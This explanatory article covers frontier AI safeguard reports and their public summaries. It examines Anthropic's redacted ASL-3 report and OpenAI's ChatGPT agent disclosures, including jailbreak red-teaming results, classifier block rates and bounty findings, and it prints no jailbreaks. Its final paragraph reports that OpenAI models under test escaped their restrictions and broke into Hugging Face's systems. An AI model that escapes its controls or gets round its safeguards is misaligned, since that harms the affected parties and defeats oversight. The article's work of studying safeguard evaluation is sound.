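# Confidential safeguard reports and public summaries of frontier AI protections

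## What safeguard reports contain and why they exist in two versions

A *safeguard report* is a developer's written argument, with evidence, that its protections against misuse are good enough to release a given AI model. Companies that build the most capable models, called frontier models, write these reports internally. The misuse that worries them most is help with biological and chemical weapons. A safeguard report usually exists in two versions. The company keeps the *full report* confidential but may show it to a few chosen outsiders. Everyone else gets either a redacted copy or a shorter text with the conclusions and part of the evidence.

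A *misuse safeguard* is any measure meant to stop people from using a model to cause harm. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, advice to developers from the UK government's AI Security Institute, covers measures that keep users from getting harmful output, measures that keep dangerous people off the system, and the upkeep needed as attackers learn. It leaves out protection against theft. Theft matters a great deal because thieves who copied a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) could run it without any filter, but developers treat theft as a separate security problem. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also treated misuse and theft separately when it strengthened both kinds of protection in May 2025.

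Until about then, developers could make an easier argument, that the model was too weak to help anyone build a weapon. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for handling severe risks, says that the company had so far relied on its models' limitations for confidence, but was close to having systems for which those limitations would not be enough. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) separates the argument that a model is unable to do the harm from the argument that its protections have held up under attack. A developer whose model can do the harm has only the second argument left. Models have reached that point in more than one field. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI placed a model at the higher of its two danger levels, Critical, for cybersecurity, and said that releasing it would require stronger safeguards.

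### The four steps of the argument

Under OpenAI's policy, a safeguard report should cover the ways severe harm could occur and the safeguards against each, details of how well those safeguards work, an assessment of the remaining risk, and any notable limits of the information. The AI Security Institute divides the work into five steps, with a separate one for regular reassessment after release. The two approaches have much the same structure. A developer says whom it is defending against, lists its defences, shows evidence that they work, and judges whether that is enough.

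A safeguard report starts with a *threat model*, a description of who might misuse the model, how, and with what skill and resources. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through the whole argument for an imaginary company. It assumes a novice attacker, defined as someone with little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks on the attempt. The choice of attacker matters because defences that would wear down an amateur who needs weeks of coaching may do very little against a trained microbiologist who needs one answer.

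The report then lists the safeguards. The imaginary company trains its model to refuse dangerous requests and checks the identity of account holders. It runs *real-time classifiers*, separate models that scan inputs and outputs as they occur and block the dangerous ones. It suspends and then bans users who keep making dangerous requests, and reports the worst cases to the police. It also pays for *jailbreaks*, tricks that get a model to answer requests it should refuse, and retrains its defences on them every 24 hours. The company uses several layers of safeguards so that if a request gets past one, another may still stop it.

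Most of the evidence comes from *red-teaming*, in which people or programs try to defeat the safeguards. In Clymer and colleagues' procedure, experts on the threat write a representative set of harmful requests. Each red-teamer tries to get them answered, and the developer grades every answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model would be without safeguards). The result is a curve for each red-teamer that plots requests fulfilled against hours spent. Bans would interrupt the red-teamers and make the curves noisy, so the developer lets them continue and counts the time a real user would have lost as hours spent. Red-teamers look above all for a *universal jailbreak*, one technique that gets past the safeguards for most questions in a dangerous field.

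The last step, judging that all this is enough, is the hardest to justify. Red-teaming measures how hard it is to reach the dangerous capability, but Google DeepMind's researchers concede that relating that difficulty to overall risk needs more research. For example, if a skilled tester needs forty hours to reach the capability, that much work might deter nearly everyone, or it might deter very few serious attackers.

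Clymer and colleagues try to close the gap with what they call an uplift model. Let *P(t)* be the chance that a novice succeeds after spending time *t* on the project, and *w(t)* the share of novices willing to spend that long. The average chance of success is then the sum of *w(t)P(t)* over all values of *t*. The developer calculates this for a world without the AI model and for a world with the model and its safeguards. Evading safeguards takes time, which shifts the *P* curve because novices need longer to reach the same chance of success. The developer then checks whether the difference in expected harm between the two worlds stays under a threshold fixed beforehand. The method's great merit is that it is explicit, but some of its inputs are surveyed expert opinions about how would-be terrorists behave, and its output can be no more reliable than those opinions.

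At OpenAI, an internal group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient and makes a recommendation. The group may consult outside experts. The company's leadership then decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Most of the people who weigh the argument therefore work for the company that wants to release the model, which is a large part of why outsiders want to read the argument themselves.

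### What one number leaves open

A short public text based on a company's safeguard report might contain a sentence like "our filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests" (an invented example). A reader cannot do much with that sentence without knowing which requests and attackers the filter was tested against, which version of the filter was used, and who did the testing.

A filter's block rate can vary widely depending on which requests are used to test it. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives block rates for a single set of filters that range from 64.6% on one public collection of questions to 100% on material from an internal biology trial. The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean the filters are weak, because the public collection leaves out the most dangerous questions and a well-aimed filter should let many of the others through. Without a description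 of the questions, a reader could mistake either number for a measure of the filters' strength.

A safeguard that blocks 99% of attempts can offer very different protection depending on which attempts get through. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, someone who rephrases one question a hundred times has a 63% chance of getting an answer (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Someone who needs thirty different answers should expect to make about 3,000 attempts, nearly all of them blocked, which gives the company many chances to notice and close the account. But if the 1% consists of requests wrapped in a universal jailbreak, an attacker who has the jailbreak can get those thirty answers in little more than thirty attempts and will set off few alarms.

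The version matters because a company can test one filter and ship another, perhaps a smaller one that costs less to run. Clymer and colleagues therefore require the tested safeguards to be a conservative stand-in for the deployed ones, so that the results don't overstate the protection. They also require red-teamers who are on average more competent than the novices they represent, with competitive resources and a real incentive to succeed. Google DeepMind's researchers would give the red team extra advantages, because a real attacker might put in far more effort. They would also keep the team separate from the people who built the defences, who may share the defences' blind spots. A 99% score is stronger evidence if paid outsiders spent a month trying to lower it than if the filter's designers tested it for an afternoon.

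Some of these facts are riskier to publish than others. The list of test requests partly shows what someone building a weapon would need to find out, and a working jailbreak is more dangerous still. Publishing either creates an *information hazard*, a risk that arises because true information becomes known, for example to an attacker. The number of testers, their pay and the hours they spent seem much less useful to an attacker.

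### Redacting, summarising and publishing nothing

A *redacted version*, such as Anthropic's May 2025 report, is the full report with passages removed. It keeps the argument in its original order, and if the company marks the gaps, readers can see where text is missing and roughly how much. Anthropic did not require these marks in its public *risk reports* until July 2026. Those reports periodically cover its catastrophic risks as a whole, including misuse.

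A *public summary* is a separate text written for publication. It is often a section of the *system card*, which some companies call a model card, the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its testing and safeguards. A summary doesn't show what its writers left out. Under OpenAI's policy, disclosures "may be redacted or summarized where necessary", for instance to keep people safe or to protect the company's intellectual property. Companies also summarise their policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, serves under European rules as the public summary of a fuller framework.

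The remaining possibility is to publish nothing. Outsiders then cannot tell a careful report in a locked drawer from a report that nobody wrote.

How much a redaction or summary hurts the reader depends on what it leaves out. A *material redaction* removes something readers need to accept or reject the report's conclusion. Most readers can follow the argument without the wording of a jailbreak if the report still says how much it extracted and how long it took to find, but they can't follow it without knowing the time. The same test applies to summaries, except that readers have to guess what was left out.

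It also matters who reads a report. The public includes academics, journalists and attackers. Competitors can read anything the public can, and may learn how to build a cheaper filter. Governments can know things about weapons that no company is allowed to know. An *outside reviewer* is a person or body, not employed by the developer, that reads non-public evidence and reports on it. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced a pilot in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study or test AI models, assess the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of OpenAI's models.

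Company boards and similar bodies also read safeguard reports, and they have some power over the people who write them. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees set up to hold the company to its mission, has been able to request an external review of a risk report, and it approves the choice of reviewers. Anthropic's policy also requires the company to share the unredacted risk report with at least 200 employees. Until July 2026, the requirement covered all staff with regular clearance.

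### From company policies to the Seoul commitments

Safeguard reports grew out of company safety policies, which set out what a developer will do if its models become dangerous. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of these policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its own that September. The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* names six companies that published policy outlines for the government's upcoming AI Safety Summit. Dedicated safeguard reports came later, and OpenAI adopted them in April 2025, noting that it was following Anthropic's example.

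The reasoning behind the two versions already appears in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed up to the commitments in May 2024. Paragraph VII commits them to public transparency about how they assess and reduce severe risks, except where openness "would increase risk or divulge sensitive commercial information" out of proportion to the benefit for society. Where they cannot publish, they "should still share more detailed information" with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments or appointed body, as appropriate."

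This commits companies to two tiers of disclosure, but only loosely. The commitments are voluntary, the text does not define a trusted actor beyond the example of governments, and "as appropriate" lets the company decide when and how much to share. It is also unclear whether the proportionality test applies to both exceptions or only to the one for commercial secrets. If it applies only to commercial secrets, any increase in risk, however slight, would excuse withholding information from the public. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) addresses the question the clause leaves open.

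By December 2025 four more companies had signed and twelve had published safety policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. They acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field, but they find the commitments too vague for outsiders to tell whether a planned response is adequate or whether a company has kept its word. An outsider who wants to know whether a particular model's protections work therefore has to look to the safeguard report, which the company publishes only in part or not at all.

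People disagree about how much of a safeguard report a developer can withhold before outsiders can no longer judge its conclusion, and about who, if anyone, should read the rest on their behalf. Defenders of confidentiality argue that the details would help attackers and rivals, so only the company and the few readers it has good reason to trust should see the full report. Advocates of publication respond that a safety claim deserves little belief if nobody outside can check it, and that companies could publish most of the evidence without giving attackers instructions. Others would give the full report to independent reviewers, who would keep the details confidential but publish their conclusions, including any disagreement with the company.

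## Anthropic's redacted safeguards report of May 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), and published a redacted version of its safeguard report defending them. Its policy requires these protections for any model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this but couldn't rule it out, so it applied the protections as a precaution.

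Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the version then in force, Anthropic owed the public only a summary of the safeguard report, and the 25 pages it published go well beyond that. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decided whether the safeguards were good enough. They had to share the underlying report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The policy also promised a roughly yearly outside review, but only of whether the company had followed its own procedures. It did not oblige anyone outside to judge whether the argument was right. (The broader risk reports came later, when Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026.)

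### What Anthropic cut

Anthropic says in a note on the second page that the report is redacted and that the internal version has more detail on sensitive matters, such as company trade secrets, information that attackers could use, and preliminary analyses that it was still refining. These are only examples, so it may have had other reasons too. Withholding information that would help attackers protects the public, but Anthropic is the main beneficiary when it keeps its trade secrets private. Withholding preliminary analyses is harder to assess, because Anthropic published one set of preliminary results, from a trial that supports its case. Readers can't tell whether the unfinished work it withheld also supports that case.

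The note doesn't link these reasons to particular passages. The main text has no black bars, brackets or blank spaces to show where material is missing. Anthropic marks only two omissions where they occur, both in an appendix that lists the evidence for each requirement of the policy. Under the requirement to map out threats, it says that the details of its threat models are "internal only", and under the one about other companies' platforms that host the model, it says that documentation exists but is confidential.

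Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published the same month, fills in a little of what the safeguard report leaves out. In it, the company explains that it withheld details of its threat models to avoid making attempted misuse more likely. It also briefly describes its partners' platforms, which have the same real-time classifiers and access rules as Anthropic's own but differ in some technical details of monitoring and the response to new jailbreaks. The safeguard report's redaction about these platforms therefore leaves out less than it appears to when the report is read alone.

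The published version may also have unmarked cuts. For example, Anthropic's policy requires a safeguard report to make recommendations on deployment, but the published version contains none.

### A standard without a number

The policy calls for measures that "make us robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic interprets this to mean it must identify the most likely ways AI could help someone build and use such a weapon, and put significant obstacles in the way. It judges largely qualitatively whether the obstacles are significant.

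Anthropic's main reason for not setting a numerical target is that nobody has the real-world statistics needed to calculate the risk. It therefore doesn't attempt the kind of estimate that Clymer and colleagues propose, which would compare expected harm with and without the model. It also argues that the policy never required perfect safeguards, since a requirement to repair breaches quickly makes sense only if some breaches will happen. When Anthropic first made the commitment, universal jailbreaks were widely available and almost anyone could use them. The company says it aimed to end that situation.

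This is a good argument against quantifying the risk of catastrophe, but a weaker one against quantifying the safeguards. A developer could decide how many hours a skilled team should need to find a universal jailbreak without knowing how many people want to build a weapon. Anthropic's policy sets no pass mark for red-teaming because the right figure depends on how well the company monitors use and repairs breaches. That makes it harder to choose a figure, but the company could have used its estimates of its repair times.

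"Significant obstacles" also sounds like a lower bar than the same policy's red-teaming requirement, which asks for evidence that realistic attackers are "highly unlikely" to get dangerous information consistently. A determined attacker could still overcome a significant obstacle. Anthropic concedes that others might interpret the standard more strictly, but its examples are extreme: guarding against every path to harm, however unlikely, or stopping 100% of attempts. It says little about demands in between, such as a minimum level of resistance on the likeliest paths.

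### What the red-teamers managed

The most detailed evidence comes from a public challenge in February 2025. Anthropic invited anyone to try to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model guarded by its *Constitutional Classifiers*. These classifiers work in real time and are trained on examples that a language model generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. An automatic grader compared each answer with those of a "helpful-only" model, which has no safeguards, and told participants whether they had passed. According to Anthropic, 339 people got past the first question and four answered all eight. Those four spent an estimated 50 hours each on average, and none spent less than 33.

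Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the web page for the challenge, reports that 13,960 people tried the system and that the 339 are those who passed at least one question. The four successes are 1.2% of the 339 and about 0.03% of everyone who tried. The safeguard report uses the smaller group, which is more likely to contain people with some skill, and this makes Anthropic's safeguards look weaker than the full count would. It also counts all four successes, although Anthropic had accepted only one of the four jailbreaks as universal and considered another borderline.

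The 50-hour average needs more careful interpretation because it comes from four people and excludes anyone who would have taken longer than the week-long challenge allowed. Participants also had help that a real attacker would lack. The grader gave them quick feedback (they needed at least 40 rounds of it on the sixth question), and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout. On the other hand, Anthropic announced cash prizes only on the third day, and 50 hours is a small part of a weapons project that takes months. Someone who gets a finished jailbreak from another person can also skip most of that work.

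*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a research paper with the same name as the web page, describes an earlier study with a smaller, invited group. The researchers invited 405 people, of whom about 183 took an active part, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten weapons questions. None of the 113 reports they received showed a jailbreak that got answers to all ten, even at half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. When the researchers required detail similar to the unprotected model's, the best tester got answers to six questions across all attempts combined. Anthropic's figure of "over 3,000 hours" is cautious. The researchers' central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, though it depends partly on testers' own accounts of their time.

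The classifiers in that study refused about 44% of ordinary traffic from Anthropic's chat service. Anthropic says in the safeguard report that it aims for fewer false alarms from its production classifiers, but it leaves out this figure. The figure matters a lot because a system that refuses nearly half of all requests will stop many attacks along with them, so its success is much weaker evidence of how well classifiers would protect a product that people would pay to use.

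### From the tested classifiers to the deployed ones

Anthropic acknowledges that neither group attacked the classifiers that the company deployed. The deployed classifiers are smaller and tuned to block fewer harmless requests, and Anthropic gives "no guarantee" that they are equally robust. The public challenge also used questions about chemical weapons, although the classifiers guarding Opus 4 at first covered only biological weapons. Anthropic discloses this second mismatch only in a footnote to the companion document.

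Anthropic tries to close the gap with automated tests. The older classifiers blocked 93.1% of attacks saved from an earlier bug bounty, in which Anthropic paid people to find flaws, and the near-final ones blocked 98.3%. The near-final ones also blocked 99.7% of 10,000 test cases that disguised 25 harmful biology questions with known jailbreak methods. The results are encouraging, but the saved attacks came from people trying to beat an early version, and nobody in that test was adapting to the new classifiers. Sharma and colleagues give a similar warning about a comparison in their paper.

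Anthropic also had better evidence, from human attacks on the near-final classifiers. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) offered invited testers up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of unreleased classifiers guarding an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The programme ended just before Opus 4 launched. In the safeguard report, Anthropic lists bounties from $1,500 to $26,000 and calculates that the top bounty pays $520 an hour if a jailbreak takes 50 hours.

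The redacted report gives far less detail about what the testers found. They discovered "several" methods that extracted relevant information, mostly in badly degraded form, and Anthropic had effective fixes for all of them. The report omits the number of testers, the hours they spent and the scores of their best attacks. A reader would learn more about Opus 4 from those figures than from the public challenge. If the full report contains them, leaving them out was a material redaction.

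*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) reported figures of this kind for "last-generation" classifiers guarding the same Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 695,000 attempts, testers found 13 attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. Four of these attacks got answers to all eight, and took an average of 27 hours to find by the testers' own account. The researchers don't say that these were the classifiers from the 2025 bounty, but the guarded model and the company that helped run the testing are the same. If they were the same classifiers, universal jailbreaks took about half as long to find as the public challenge suggested. These classifiers refused only 0.073% of ordinary traffic, so they were much closer to a usable product than the prototype that refused 44%.

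The same paper describes a newer system that held up better. Over an estimated 1,736 hours, testers found one serious attack on it and no universal jailbreak. According to a footnote, an intermediate version had also survived its bounty without a universal jailbreak, but experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for it, using substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty that turns up no universal jailbreak therefore doesn't rule out that a stronger team could find one. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's shorter account for general readers, omits the experts' findings.

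Contrary evidence also emerged when Opus 4 came out. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, reported in *Claude 4 You* that FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, had found a simple universal jailbreak in a six-hour test, far less than the 33-hour minimum from the public challenge.

### Whether a successful jailbreak helps anyone

Anthropic also argues that even a successful jailbreak often makes the model's answers worse, because the model has to work around whatever trick hides the request. A novice who gets vague or mistaken instructions may be no better off than with a search engine.

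Part of the evidence comes from the scores in the public challenge. Anthropic states that the unprotected model's average score was "consistently much higher" than that of successful jailbreaks. Its published table supports this for seven of the eight questions, but on the second question the jailbreaks scored slightly higher, 4.8 against 4.4. Outsiders can catch this small mistake only because Anthropic published the scores. Across all eight questions, the jailbreaks earned about 70% of the unprotected model's points. Anthropic acknowledges that participants moved on as soon as they passed a question, so they might have extracted more if they had continued.

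The other part is a trial that Anthropic describes in an appendix. The 24 participants had scientific or technical backgrounds but no experience in biology, and they had up to 16 hours to write a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus. Eight had only internet search, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a safeguarded model and a tool that applied a jailbreak developed by an expert red-teamer. Biosecurity specialists then graded the plans against a rubric prepared beforehand.

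The group with the unprotected model did significantly better than the other two. Anthropic found no statistically significant difference between the jailbreak and internet search groups, and concluded that this jailbreak badly degrades the model's abilities. That conclusion is plausible, but with eight people per group the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The jailbreak group also had technical trouble at the start, so Anthropic gave it an extra day. The result concerns only one jailbreak, and Anthropic warns against assuming that others would perform as badly.

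Later measurements support that warning. Cunningham and colleagues tested Opus 4 on advanced science questions, and it scored 74.2% normally, 32.3% under one type of attack and 49% under another. They found the difference between the attacks worrying because it suggests that attackers can probably develop jailbreaks that do less damage to the model's performance.

### The forecast and the assumption beneath it

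Anthropic expects some jailbreaks to succeed, so the speed of its response matters. It says that it can often adjust its classifiers within 1 to 10 days. To test the method, its researchers split about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming by date, had a language model write variations on the older attacks, and trained a classifier on the results. The success rate of the newer attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%, but false alarms on one set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, though deploying it could take days.

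Anthropic expects highly effective universal jailbreaks to be publicly available on no more than one day in every five to ten. This forecast is the closest the report comes to a numerical standard, but Anthropic doesn't show how it arrived at the figure. If each repair took five days, for example, one day in ten would mean a new public jailbreak about every 50 days.

How reassuring this is depends on how attackers would use the model. Anthropic assumes that a novice would need dozens of answers spread over weeks or months, as problems came up in the work. Such a person would lose access most of the time. But someone who could collect a complete plan in one sitting would need access only once. Anthropic acknowledges this possibility and says it has no confident view of how likely it is, but it "provisionally" leaves such threats out of its main analysis.

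The evidence for that decision presumably lies in the threat models, which the company keeps internal. It says it consulted Deloitte, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and a workshop run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, among others, but it publishes no statement from any of them on whether the assumption is right. Withholding the threat models is the most important redaction in the document and one of the easiest to defend, since a full account of which routes to a weapon are most practical for a novice would be an information hazard. But without that account, an outsider can't judge whether a jailbreak that works one day in ten is a minor or a serious problem.

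### Which claims outsiders can check

The table sorts the main claims by the best way to check them using only the public documents and ordinary access to the model.

| Best available check | Anthropic's claim | What the check can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the text | The safeguards meet the ASL-3 standard as Anthropic interprets it | Readers can compare the interpretation with the policy's wording and dispute it |
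| Reading the text | Jailbreaks in the public challenge gave less detail than an unprotected model | The published scores bear this out for seven of eight questions |
| Reading the text | The red-teaming results may not carry over to the deployed classifiers | The stated differences in size and tuning support the caveat, and the companion document adds the difference in subject |
| Testing from outside | Universal jailbreaks take skilled people a long time to find | Independent red-teamers can try, though grading the answers takes expertise |
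| Testing from outside | Highly effective public jailbreaks exist on at most one day in five to ten | Outsiders can watch public forums and test what they find, but need their own definition of "highly effective" |
| Testing from outside | Anthropic can often repair a jailbreak within 1 to 10 days | Whoever reported it can try it again |
| Trust | The likeliest attackers need guidance over weeks or months | None without the internal threat models |
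| Trust | Testing before release found few effective jailbreaks, all of them fixable | None without the counts, hours and scores |
| Trust | A known jailbreak gave novices no significant advantage | Readers can criticise the design, but can't regrade the plans or try the jailbreak |
| Trust | Vetting stops attackers from exploiting exemptions for trusted users | Readers know what kinds of things Anthropic examines, but not how strictly or with what results |

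## What OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI disclosed about misuse safeguards

In 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI described their misuse safeguards in system cards and similar documents. OpenAI disclosed the most, including a summary of an internal safeguard report. Google DeepMind and xAI each published some of their material weeks after releasing the model it covered.

### What OpenAI promises to publish

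OpenAI's April 2025 policy requires more detail inside the company than it promises to the public. Besides the four contents of a Safeguards Report, staff must choose a measure and an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard. The policy suggests measures such as how much effort red-teamers need to succeed, how long the company takes to fix a known jailbreak, and how many accounts a tester can open without detection.

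For a model at the High danger level or above, OpenAI promises to publish "information about safeguards", the scope of its testing and its reasons for releasing the model. It doesn't promise to publish the Safeguards Report or the thresholds. It will have outsiders attack the safeguards only if it decides that a release warrants this and good testers are available. OpenAI also promised to keep publishing its findings with each frontier model in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the policy.

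One Safeguards Report can cover several releases, so outsiders can't tell from the product list how many reports exist. OpenAI does not appear to have published any in full.

### The ChatGPT agent summary

The fullest public summary covers ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses the web, runs code and carries out long tasks. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High as a precaution. One section of OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) is a "public summary of our internal Safeguards Report". OpenAI writes there that the internal report has further details unsuitable for publication, "such as information potentially useful to attackers". It also says that it is sharing "select results" of its tests, but does not specify what it left out or where.

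OpenAI is more open than Anthropic about its threat model. It defends against novices who want to make and use a known biological weapon, and against experts who want to do the same or modify one. It worked with outside specialists to map how an attacker might obtain or alter a known respiratory virus. It then identified as "critical" the steps that an attacker has to get past, that many kinds of attacker share, and where AI would help a great deal. It also lists ways to evade the safeguards, including spreading questions over several accounts and taking over someone else's account.

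The summary omits the critical steps and how much skill and money OpenAI assumes attackers have. Leaving out the critical steps is easy to defend, since a list of them would help someone plan an attack. It is harder to see how knowing the assumed budget would help an attacker.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI assumes that an attacker would have to question the model persistently over weeks or months. Another part of the same system card gives some reason to doubt this. Two virologists from SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that Anthropic also consulted, spent about ten hours trying to get dangerous help from the agent. They found that they could "stack" tasks more effectively than with earlier models, so that a single interaction covered background knowledge, experimental design, protocols and practical assistance. An attacker would still face months of laboratory work and would probably return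 to the model with new problems. But a short-lived jailbreak can do more damage when a single interaction provides more help. OpenAI doesn't discuss this finding when it argues that the remaining risk is small.

### The layers and their scores

OpenAI trained the agent to refuse requests for help with weapons and to avoid detailed, practical answers on dual-use biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. A fast classifier checks all of the agent's traffic and passes anything related to biology to a slower reasoning model, which decides whether a response is safe to show. OpenAI also searches conversations for signs of weapons work, bans the users responsible and may report extreme cases to the police.

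The card gives a score for each of the first three layers:

| Layer | Test material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model training | Prompts from red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety | 87.9% safe answers (77.9% for the earlier o4-mini) |
| Model training | Risky prompts resembling real traffic | 96.9% safe answers (90.5% for o4-mini) |
| Fast classifier | Material resembling real traffic | Caught 96.0% of biology content |
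| Reasoning monitor | Deliberately hard cases, including past successful jailbreaks | Caught 83.8% of dangerous content |

These figures are more useful than a single block rate because they show where the system depends on its later layers. They don't show how well the layers work together. If the layers failed independently, about 2.4% of the expert red-teamers' prompts would get a dangerous answer past all three (0.121 × (1 − 0.960 × 0.838)). But OpenAI tested the layers on different material, and a disguise that gets a prompt past the model may well get it past the monitors too. The true rate could be much higher or lower, and OpenAI doesn't report one for the whole system.

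OpenAI also doesn't report how often its monitors block harmless requests in normal use. This matters because a safeguard can resist attacks and still block many ordinary requests, as Anthropic's prototype classifiers did when they refused 44% of ordinary traffic. In the hard cases, 64.7% of what OpenAI's reasoning monitor flagged was dangerous, and OpenAI accepts some false alarms to catch more dangerous content. OpenAI reports "system reliability" above 99.9% for both monitors but doesn't define the term.

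The card gives only one of the efficacy thresholds that the policy requires, which is that the fast classifier must catch at least 95% of biology content.

### What the testers found

Sixteen experienced red-teamers with biosafety-related doctorates attacked an early version of OpenAI's full system. They made 179 submissions, of which 110 contained conversations the testers considered unsafe and 16 scored above OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk. OpenAI says it either fixed each of the 16 or decided on review that the content was allowed. It doesn't say how many fell into each group, so readers can't tell how many were real failures. Nor can they tell how hard the failures were to produce, because OpenAI leaves out the thresholds and the hours the testers spent.

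Outside organisations also found failures. FAR.AI tested the agent for 40 hours over two weeks and found three partial vulnerabilities, which got past some layers of safeguards but not all. It warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, which could be a single point of failure. But it concluded that the agent seemed more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way. OpenAI published the criticism as well as this favourable finding, which makes the finding more credible.

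The UK's AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing and repair. It began with an older model and earlier safeguards, but the attacks also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. Its testers could read the monitors' reasoning and OpenAI's content policy, which made their job easier than a real attacker's, but they used questions that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI says it patched all seven attacks and would give the institute the updated system for further testing. When the system card came out, readers had only OpenAI's word that the patches worked. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also had early access, but the card gives no results from it.

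OpenAI also ran two days of red-teaming traffic through its system for catching abusive users. Reviewers examined and banned every red-teamer active in that period, though OpenAI doesn't say how long the bans took. This result is good evidence that the company can catch people who attack its safeguards constantly, but weaker evidence that it can catch a patient attacker who mixes a few dangerous questions with ordinary ones.

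### The novice quizzes

OpenAI tested whether ChatGPT agent, with its safeguards in place, helped beginners. In the main part of the study, contractors trained in science or technology, but not biology, took two 60-minute quizzes on making abrin (a plant toxin) or anthrax. They could use search engines and other ordinary resources for one quiz and ChatGPT agent for the other.

| Quiz | Average score without the agent | Average score with the agent |
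|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) |

OpenAI concluded that the agent had no large effect, which it defined as 0.6 standard deviations or more. The anthrax results support this well, but the abrin results are less clear. Their published averages and margins imply a benefit of about a quarter of a standard deviation, with a 95% range from slightly below zero to nearly 0.7, so a moderate benefit is quite possible.

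A bigger problem is that the quizzes lasted only an hour. OpenAI's threat model concerns people who keep trying for weeks or months, and seven experts who tried a version without safeguards concluded that the real threat comes from a resourceful novice willing to persist. The quizzes are weak evidence of what such a person could do, yet OpenAI cites them as its evidence that users are unlikely to assemble dangerous knowledge by asking harmless-looking questions across many sessions. Anthropic's trial had only eight people in each group, but they had up to 16 hours.

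### The risk OpenAI accepted

OpenAI claims in the summary that, with the safeguards in place, users "cannot cause severe harm" by the routes in its threat model. Its closing assessment is more modest, accepting that someone may discover a new universal jailbreak after release. OpenAI considers this risk small enough because such jailbreaks are hard to find, attackers risk a ban, and the company expects to spot and fix the ones that become public. It gives no target for how quickly it will do so, whereas Anthropic estimated 1 to 10 days.

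The closing assessment also covers four smaller risks: disputed boundaries between permitted and forbidden biology, gradual leaks across sessions, abuse of a planned programme for vetted customers, and dangerous text that appears briefly while the agent works, before a monitor blocks the final answer. OpenAI disclosed the last risk even though it is a specific weakness that an attacker could look for. It doesn't report how often any of the four happened in testing.

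OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* of August 2025 used a similar format. It disclosed that the AI Security Institute had found a jailbreak that got past every layer of protection, and that OpenAI was still fixing the problem. OpenAI argued that anyone developing this jailbreak in practice would have set off many alarms and eventually lost their account. That may be true, but it makes the case for release depend on account monitoring, and OpenAI had published little evidence about that monitoring.

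### OpenAI's practice in late 2026

OpenAI still publishes its evidence mainly through system cards. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI records its risk assessments in a Model Report and publishes "details" of them in system cards or elsewhere. It also documents why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would fail. Outsiders who knew those conditions could tell what kind of news should make them stop trusting the safeguards, but the framework does not commit OpenAI to publishing them.

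The Preparedness Framework, the policy behind OpenAI's Safeguards Reports, is also due to change. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework. One reason was that in July, OpenAI models being tested escaped their restrictions and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Much of OpenAI's new safety work has since concerned what models do on their own during training.

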